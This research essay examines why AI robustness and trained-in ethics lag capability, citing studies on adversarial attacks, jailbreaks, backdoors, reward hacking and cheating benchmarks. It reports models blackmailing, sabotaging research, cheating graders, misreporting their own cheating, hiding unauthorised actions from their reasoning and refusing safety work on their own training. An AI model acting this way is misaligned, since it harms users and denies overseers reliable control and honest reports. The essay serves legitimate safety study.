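*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that another obstacle can exist, a trade-off between robustness and accuracy that more data cannot remove. Suppose the refund shop wants software to tell honest claims from false ones. The parcel's tracking record points to the right answer 95 per cent of the time, and nobody can alter it. The wording of a claim contains hundreds of faint clues that together are almost always right, but an attacker can reverse them all.

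The tracking record is misleading for 500 out of 10,000 claims. To be right on 99 per cent of claims, the software can make at most 100 mistakes, so it must follow the wording over the tracking record in at least 400 of those 500, or 80 per cent. An attacker can rewrite the other 9,500 claims so that their wording also contradicts the tracking record, and the software will get at least 80 per cent of those wrong. Under attack, it will be right on at most 1,900 of the 10,000 claims, or 19 per cent. Software that used only the tracking record would be right 95 per cent of the time, with or without an attack.

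This trade-off exists only because the shop has no tamper-proof clue better than the tracking record. If that record were right 99.9 per cent of the time, the software could be both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, the state-of-the-art classifiers of 2021 to 2024 became more accurate on both altered and unaltered images, so they had not yet reached a point where improving accuracy on one meant losing accuracy on the other.

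A classifier's accuracy under attack cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy on the same images, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. But the gap between the two can shrink. It was about 40 percentage points for the network Schmidt's team trained in 2018 and 20 for the 2024 record-holder.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images by scale alone would take about 10^30 calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That estimate assumes 2024 training methods, and the same team had just matched the previous record with 20 per cent less computing. Their best classifier's score rose from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent when they left out images that people could no longer classify correctly after the attack.

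*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more encouraging effect of model size, with the attack success rate on image models falling by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase. But the attacks included random noise and masks over parts of the picture, so the result is better evidence of robustness to accidental changes than to a determined attacker.

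### Scaling in language models

For language models, the evidence is more mixed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models into classifiers and attacked them by adding short strings of text. Their main family of models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Without safety training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time on the largest. On spam detection, a model of 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth of its size.

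Howe's team then trained the classifiers on attacked examples. At every model size, if the defender doubled their computing, an attacker could cancel out the benefit without doubling their own. However, the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and the team thinks it might eventually pass to the defender.

Canale's (2026) reanalysis of their data, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, supports that possibility. It found that the computing needed to push the attack success rate below 10 per cent grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.78). At that rate, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much defensive training, so defence takes up a falling share of total computing. The data cover simple classifiers, and Canale makes no claim about today's leading models. He also shows that if several problems grow at different rates, measurements on small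 models will underestimate how fast the total burden grows in large ones.

Capability may help more directly in reasoning models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero without adversarial training, although some attacks still worked. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning.

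If worst-case goals are the main obstacle, robustness should keep improving but stay behind ordinary performance, with each further gain requiring more resources. The CIFAR-10 results fit that prediction well. Canale's estimate suggests that the extra resources needed may at least be manageable for language models.

### Attackers adapt to each defence

Robustness may improve more slowly than capability because attackers study each new defence and look for what it misses, whereas a mathematics problem stays the same after a model learns to solve it. Old attacks therefore become a poor test of robustness. To build the language benchmark ANLI, people wrote questions that fooled the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues found that by 2024 ANLI scores had an 81.5 per cent correlation with capability, much like an ordinary test of reasoning. The correlation was 97.9 per cent for ImageNet-A,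 a fixed collection of photographs that are hard to classify. When an attack program instead searched for the best way to alter each picture, the correlation was −41.8 per cent.

A developer who keeps testing models with last year's attacks may see robustness rise steadily with capability while new attacks work as well as ever. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to a particular defence get past published protections against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

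Training against one attack gives some protection against others. In Howe's experiments, classifiers trained to resist attack text at the end of a message also resisted a weaker kind of attack in the same place. Larger models resisted fairly well when the attacker moved the text slightly earlier, but no model of any size did so reliably when the text came at the beginning.

Attackers can also use AI. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested how well language models could jailbreak one another in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This gives the developers of the leading models an advantage at release, but it may not last. As stronger attacking models become available, an unchanged chatbot will become easier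 to jailbreak, even though its score on a mathematics test will stay the same.

If this explanation is right, the gap should last as long as people have reasons to attack. It doesn't have to widen, because developers can also use better models to find weaknesses. Adaptation by attackers cannot explain why chatbots hallucinate when asked honest questions, or why agents fail unpredictably on routine tasks, because nobody is attacking in those cases.

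### Good judgement is hard to check

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) contrasts mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, with ethical deliberation, which has no answer key. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that an answer to an open-ended request may also be good in some respects and bad in others. A single mark of right or wrong therefore loses much of the information.

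*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the effect of the kind of feedback from the effect of the amount of data. Some models learned from an automatic checker, and others from a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The table gives their results on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models answer open-ended requests.

| Training questions | Automatic checker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
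| Mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Questions from the web, on many subjects | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Ordinary chat requests | – | 61.2 |

Another model, trained with an automatic checker on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3. Suitable feedback made models better at open-ended requests, while more checkable questions did not. The model trained on chat requests also nearly matched the mathematics-trained model on mathematics and code, so it improved with little loss in those areas.

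A reward model usually learns from people's preferences, and people sometimes prefer flattery to an unwelcome truth. It can also be fooled. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three related reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but inserting sentences into an answer to raise its score worked more often on the larger models. During training, a model in effect searches for answers that its reward model will score highly, as an attacker would. Using a reward model where there is no answer key therefore brings back part of the worst-case problem.

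The record on faults partly fits this explanation. References are easy to check in a database, and the best models now rarely invent them. Flattery is harder to score automatically, and it has grown worse. But wrong answers to factual questions are also easy to check, and models kept guessing because popular benchmarks rewarded it. Jailbreaks also fit poorly, since another model can usually recognise instructions for making a weapon.

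If poor feedback is the main cause, the gap should narrow one subject at a time as developers find better ways to score answers. Detailed lists of criteria have already helped in medicine and science, according to *Reward Modeling*. Progress may be much slower on moral questions where thoughtful people disagree, because developers would first have to decide whose judgement to use.

### Developers have invested less

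The simplest explanation is that companies have put more effort into making models capable, because capability sells. Counts of research papers roughly indicate the effort put into safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 34 accepted papers from 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's sample) and 1,282 from 2025 (6.4 per cent) as AI safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a broader category, safety and reliability, but counts only research on generative AI. Between January 2020 and March 2025, this category made up 20 per cent of papers from AI companies (255 of 1,272) and 14 per cent of those from universities (438 of 3,140).

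Counting papers is a poor substitute for knowing how much money, staff and computing power safety research gets. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capability research secret, so safety's share of publications may be larger than its share of spending. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly received far less computing power than the company had promised. Some safety research also doesn't deal with worst cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a small pilot survey of alignment research that found no worst-case testing in papers on training from human feedback or on interpretability.

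Cases where developers do make the effort are better evidence for this explanation. In Howe's experiments, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90 per cent to below 20. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general capability gains would have. Anthropic's targeted training nearly eliminated blackmail in the company's own tests.

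Differences between companies also suggest that robustness depends partly on how much developers spend on it. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the choice of developer accounted for about a third of the variation in models' avoidance of blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) attributes differences between model generations largely to safety training and task-specific tuning. These comparisons cannot prove that spending caused the differences, because developers also vary in their methods and in how readily their models refuse.

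Low investment probably explains much of the gap between capability and robustness in models like Grok 4.5, which lacked protections that its competitors already had. It explains much less of the gap in the best-defended models, which specialists can still break within hours or days. If low investment were the whole explanation, companies could close the gap whenever they chose to pay for it.

An experiment by Canale suggests why spending may bring quick gains at first and slower ones later. He planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in models of five sizes. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor, but without that knowledge, it survived general safety training in four of the five models.

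## Direct tests of ethical behaviour trained into models

Canale's backdoor experiment also illustrates a difficulty with training ethics into a model. Developers can correct the misbehaviour they know about, but they need the model to behave well in situations they haven't listed. Jailbreaks and hallucinations are only indirect evidence of whether it will. A model that resists every jailbreak may still cheat on tasks when nobody is attacking it, and one that invents a reference may be ignorant rather than dishonest.

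More direct tests give a model a goal and an opportunity to reach it by lying, cheating or harming someone, then record what it does.

### Teaching the right action and teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared ways to train good behaviour. They placed Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in three kinds of fictional dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

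The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced similar dilemmas and chose not to misbehave, but the model's rate of misbehaviour only fell to 15 per cent. When they used transcripts in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

A very different set of examples worked at least as well with far less data. In each example, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude advised them. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) describe in *Scaling Laws* as a 20,000-word document about the model's values, character and ethical framework. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

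The table compares the methods. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% or less |

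Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of problems. The model trained to give advice did best on the audits' overall measure. A developer who checked only the original dilemmas would have thought both methods had nearly solved the problem. Training on cases that resemble a test can therefore remove a warning sign while leaving most of the misbehaviour in place.

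This finding makes Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate less reassuring, because Anthropic had trained that model on dilemmas much like the test. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is better evidence of progress, because it scored zero on the test without being trained on similar dilemmas.

Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably also reduced its blackmail rate, from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement from documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning.

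All these results come from Anthropic's own tests, mostly on its small and mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

### How far the training carries over

Jack Lindsey, another Anthropic researcher, who leads a team that studies how models think, was less hopeful. In December 2026 he wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He had earlier discussed how models can slip out of the character they learn in training, in the podcast *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026).

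Lindsey's statement is compatible with Kutasov's results, because Kutasov's team reported the best of many sets of examples it tried, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. His statement is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it carries weight because he works at the company whose methods had looked so promising.

How well training carries over to a new situation depends on how different that situation is. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a program to recognise forks. For a program trained on pictures of several forks, another fork of similar design is an easy test, and a wooden fork with two prongs is a much harder one. According to the essay, most tests of AI are closer to the easy kind.

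Narrow improvements can now come quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had searched the literature for ways to correct misbehaviour in AI models, tested them and kept those that worked. According to Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, this improved scores for all ten kinds of misbehaviour it worked on without making the models less capable. But Anthropic measured each improvement on a benchmark for that fault, so we do not know how the models would behave in situations unlike those in the benchmark.

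Misbehaviour learned on one task can spread further than developers expect. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that further training on human preferences made the model appear aligned in conversation but left it misaligned when programming. Telling the model during training that it was free to cheat greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, possibly because the model then didn't learn to associate cheating with doing wrong.

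### Cheating for a better score

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measured it in 25 scenarios, and Fakti.bg reports rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of work, including mathematics, writing and protein design. For most kinds of work, the researchers left a clue that led to something the agent should not use, such as another candidate's answer.

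| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 47% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Both tests found large differences between developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's ranking, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found much lower rates, from 0 to 13.9 per cent across 13 models, but these also varied sharply with how developers trained the models after pretraining.

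An average can hide very uneven behaviour. In *CheatBench*, GPT-6 Astra never cheated on software engineering but always cheated on long calculations that it was supposed to do without code. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2 per cent of board games and in all of its work for clients. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions at work. That may well be true, but it does not show how often the model cheats on calculations.

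A model can state in writing that an action would be wrong and still take it. In one trial, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's file. It wrote that it should not look because using the colleague's work would misrepresent its own abilities, then opened the file in its next action.

Cheating may have become more common as agents became more capable. On matched tasks, three newer models found more opportunities to cheat than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and took a larger share of them. But cheating can also fall quickly. Across the nine kinds of work other than a chat test of sycophancy, the average cheating rate was 49 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and about 11 per cent for Opus 5.5.

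### Bad examples from other agents

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but agents increasingly work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads between agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions were not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

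Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that saw them still cheated.

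Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when these networks moved on to a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Some agents may have treated acceptance as permission to cheat. When Vaid told lone agents only that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 44 per cent cheated. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut GPT-4.1's rate of copying an accepted cheat from 86 to 44 per cent. A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass, which could explain why many agents copied cheats that had been rejected.

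These experiments may exaggerate how readily agents would cheat in ordinary work. Every task contained a faulty test. Phan and colleagues avoided obviously impossible tasks because an agent may think the assignment is broken and try to repair it. About 80 per cent of Vaid's agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

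Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82 per cent cheated if the system had already accepted it. An agent that behaves well alone may therefore need testing again in a team that includes some misbehaving agents.

### Behaving well because the grader rewards it

A model might also behave well only because it has learned that good behaviour scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

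The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

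| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version. A developer who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. Results in the other condition suggest that the model had mostly become more responsive to the grader.

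The experiment covers only a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Because these versions had no safety training, the results are evidence about what capability training alone can do, and the released o3 may behave differently. The same method produced a sensible result on another model. After a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat on coding tests, the average effect of the grader's supposed preference on its coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

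### Whether models report their own cheating

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in cybersecurity exercises, where a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to break the rules without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for the five models, from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

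When AISI's researchers questioned the models, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Suppose a model cheats in 12 runs and describes five of those attempts as wrong. A supervisor who relied on the model's judgement would get no clear warning about the other seven. Agents are also bad at predicting which tasks they will fail, but that is a separate weakness.

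The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal unauthorised actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 per cent of its cases, but this may mean little because that model controls how much it writes. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

AISI's exercises may be a harsh test of honesty. They require a model to hack one system while leaving others alone, so the boundary is easier to misunderstand than in most office work. AISI accepts that some models may have thought their actions were within the rules. But its automated monitor probably missed some cheating, so the true rates may be higher.

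### Why ethics is harder to verify than facts

Ethical behaviour is harder to test than factual accuracy because people disagree about how an ethical model should behave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, citing concerns such as involvement in their own training. Some people would regard these refusals as principled objections, and others as obstruction of work meant to make the models safe.

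Small changes of wording can also affect whether an action is cheating. Phan and colleagues changed the instructions in a chess test from beating the best chess algorithms to demonstrating chess ability against other players, and agents then cheated much less. An agent told to beat the best algorithms might reasonably think it could use one itself.

Serious ethical failures may be too rare to appear in a short test. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate "very close to 0%" because agents have many chances to cheat each day. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent with 20 such chances a day would cheat about once every six days. Most of those cheats might be trivial, but the rate does not measure how bad the worst one would be.

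The worst failures may also look nothing like the scenarios testers planned. In July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes AI agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The incident is evidence that a test can miss a danger nobody thought to include. It is weaker evidence about how often ordinary users would see such behaviour, because AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters.

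Models may also recognise a test of their ethics, and this can reveal which answer will look good. Recognising a factual quiz doesn't help in the same way, because the model still needs to know the answer. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 identified a conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user. Suspicion does not always improve behaviour. In *CheatBench*, agents that wrote that someone might be testing their honesty cheated no less often than the others. But models can recognise a test without writing that they have, so this comparison cannot rule out that recognising a test makes them behave better.

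### Where ethics may be easier

Models already have broad moral knowledge, so developers may not need to teach them much that is new. More capable models score higher on the ETHICS benchmark, and METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that models that had cheated on its tasks disavowed cheating when asked. A model can work out from general principles that falsifying a safety log is wrong without having seen that case, which it could not do for a fact like an obscure person's birthday. This may be why Kutasov's team needed only 3 million tokens of ethical advice to change how a model acted in quite different situations.

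Many ethical questions are not seriously disputed. Almost everyone condemns blackmail and faked records, and a computer can record whether an agent opened a file it was supposed to leave alone. Developers can use such cases for training and testing, even if they never agree on the harder ones. The low cheating rates of some recent models suggest that developers can reduce this kind of misbehaviour by working on it.

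Stated principles may also help a model learn more from each example. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the specification used in the first stage. The method substantially reduced misbehaviour in tests like Anthropic's blackmail dilemma. It also makes the choice of principles more important, because a bad principle could affect a model's behaviour as widely as a good one.

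## What the record implies for the dates in a safety plan

Even if developers can teach ethics to a model fairly cheaply, a safety plan has to say when the teaching will be good enough to rely on. People who distrust plans with near dates usually argue along these lines:

1. AI capability tends to arrive sooner than planners expect.
2. Safety problems such as jailbreaks and hallucination tend to last longer than planners expect.
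3. Built-in ethics resembles those problems.
4. A plan that needs reliable built-in ethics by a near date will therefore probably miss it.

If safety problems take longer to solve than planned, and building ethics into AI is a similar problem, the plan will miss its date however slowly capability advances. The delay is more dangerous if capability arrives early. A company that finishes a safeguard a year late adds little risk if the AI that needs it is also a year late.

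### How well the premises hold up

The scored forecasts support the claim about capability well for 2021 and 2022 but only partly for 2025, when some forecasters expected too much progress. AI companies, which write the safety plans, have also been surprised, even though they can see their own unreleased models. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at both companies. Her account rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and alarmed employees may be more willing than relaxed ones to talk to a journalist.

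There is less evidence that safety problems take longer to solve than planned. Few past promises failed, most of those were about hallucination, and some faults disappeared within months of being described. Defenders of the claim can reply that developers mostly eliminated faults they could name and train against. Jailbreaks and prompt injection, which require a model to handle inputs nobody listed, have become smaller problems but haven't disappeared. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why deception and sycophancy faults disappeared about as often as reasoning faults in Queen and Zou's retest.

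How closely built-in ethics resembles jailbreak resistance depends on what the plan needs it for. The resemblance is weak if the plan only requires that a model seldom cheats at office work, because nobody is attacking the model, it can already identify cheating as wrong, and the best models' cheating rates have fallen quickly. The resemblance is much closer if the plan gives the model unsupervised control of something important. Its ethical behavior must then hold in situations its developers never imagined and against people who want it to fail, and anyone who can talk a model out of a refusal may also be able to talk it into acting unethically. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who resigned from Anthropic as saying that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", which may be enough for office work but not for unsupervised control.

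### Learning from other people's projects

Planners in other fields also miss their dates. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people planning a project concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. They therefore tend to underestimate costs and completion times, a mistake known as the planning fallacy.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. He said that about 40 per cent had given up and the others had needed seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used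 the curriculum.

The expert had all this information when he wrote down his own estimate, but he hadn't thought to use it. Reference-class forecasting is meant to make planners use such information. They choose a class of similar past projects, find out how those projects turned out, and place their own project within that range of outcomes. In practice, this means moving the estimate towards the class average and widening the range around it. Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 per cent for railways, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 per cent for roads. The forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. A planner who thinks a railway will cost £1 billion should expect something nearer £1.45 billion.

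Flyvbjerg attributes these errors to some planners' sincere overoptimism and to others' deliberate understatement of costs to get their projects approved. An AI company that wants permission to keep building is prone to the same optimism and has the same incentive to understate how long it will take to make its systems safe.

The method is hard to apply to AI safety because so few dated promises have been checked against outcomes, and the missed ones mostly concern a single problem. Flyvbjerg accepts that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases may not predict an unprecedented outcome. One substitute is to ask how long AI's known problems have lasted and to treat built-in ethics as another problem of the same kind.

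### The chance that a problem lasts two more years

Suppose a plan written now needs a problem to be gone by December 2028. The table gives the chance that the problem will still exist then, based on three classes of past problem.

| Class | What we know about it | Calculation | Chance of lasting two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | Open for 13 years | 13 / (13 + 2) | 87% |
| Chatbot jailbreaks | Open for 4 years | 4 / (4 + 2) | 67% |
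| Language-model faults that expired | Average life of 16 months | e^(−24/16) | 22% |

The first two figures come from a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, you are as likely to be in the first half of that life as in the second, so it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. More generally, something that has lasted T years will last at least another t years with probability T/(T + t), so older problems are less likely to end soon. Under this rule, jailbreaks have a 20 per cent chance of ending in the next year and adversarial images have a 7 per cent chance.

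Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that Gott's argument is sound only for something whose age you don't know. Once you know the age, your prediction should depend on how long you expect such things to last. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age. Each dog had an even chance of doing so under Gott's rule, and Caves offered odds of two to one, but Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008.

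The rule failed for the dogs because everybody knows roughly how long dogs live. Caves derives that the rule works only if the probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T². The chance of surviving to age T is then proportional to 1/T, and dividing the chance of reaching T + t by the chance of reaching T gives T/(T + t). This assumption contains no natural timescale, so it suits a phenomenon about which we know nothing except its age.

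For adversarial images, we know more than the problem's age. Between 2021 and 2024, the record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose by 7.1 points to 73.7 per cent. Human accuracy would be about 90 per cent, which classifiers would reach in about 2031 if progress continued at the same rate. The chance that the problem outlasts 2028 is therefore probably higher than 87 per cent. Caves argues more generally that watching how something develops usually tells you more than its age does.

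The 22 per cent comes from assuming instead that a problem is equally likely to end in any month, however old it is. Lifetimes then follow an exponential curve, and with an average of 16 months, about half of the surviving problems disappear each year. This assumption may suit faults that developers find by routine testing and remove in the next model. It fits jailbreaks badly, because it gives a problem only a 5 per cent chance (e^(−48/16)) of lasting four years. Jailbreaks have lasted that long, which is good evidence that they belong in another class.

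The average of 16 months is also too short, because it appears to cover only the 22 faults that expired in Queen and Zou's retest and not the other 28. Under the exponential assumption, the usual correction divides the total time that all the faults have lasted so far by the number that expired. If the other 28 had lasted two years each (an invented figure), the average would be (22 × 16 + 28 × 24) / 22, or about 47 months. A fault's chance of lasting two more years would rise from 22 to 60 per cent.

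The definition of an ending also differs between the classes. Queen and Zou counted a fault as expired when at most a fifth of its original effect remained, whereas for the jailbreak figure the problem stays open as long as any jailbreak works. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If an early chatbot would have failed to refuse most of those requests, jailbreaks have already expired by Queen and Zou's standard, at least on that test.

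Someone applying this method to built-in ethics must also decide when the problem began. Gott's rule gives a 67 per cent chance that the problem will outlast 2028 if it began with ChatGPT four years ago, and an 83 per cent chance if it began in 2016, when Amodei says he first worked on AI's risks.

The choice of class therefore largely determines the answer. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing one as a matter of "both art and science", and the choice is mostly art for built-in ethics, though mostly science for a railway. A person who is unsure could combine the classes. For example, a 60 per cent chance that ethics will behave like jailbreaks and a 40 per cent chance that it will behave like the expired faults would give 0.6 × 67 + 0.4 × 22, or 49 per cent. Replacing the 22 per cent for expired faults with the corrected 60 per cent would give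 64 per cent.

These numbers make it hard to be confident that a two-year plan will meet its date, though they don't establish that it will probably miss. Putting the chance of a miss below 25% requires being almost certain that built-in ethics belongs with the short-lived faults, and also accepting the uncorrected figure for how long those faults last.

### What the solved mathematics changes

Events in mathematics in 2026 are a reason to doubt all such calculations. In November 2024 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open for 165 years. Gott's rule would have given it a 165/167 chance, or 98.8 per cent, of staying open for two more. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a better-grounded estimate, based on when the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and settled. Their survival closely fits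 an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which also gives 98.8 per cent. Bergal suggested the figure might help people guess how long open theoretical problems in AI would take to solve. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026.

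A single surprise of this kind would prove little. If 100 conjectures each had a 1.2 per cent chance of being settled within two years, we should expect about one to be settled, and people would talk about that one. But AI has settled many other open questions this year, and Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of proofs. The Decoder describes the mixed feelings of Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician who once predicted that computers would transform pure mathematics during the next century. GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on.

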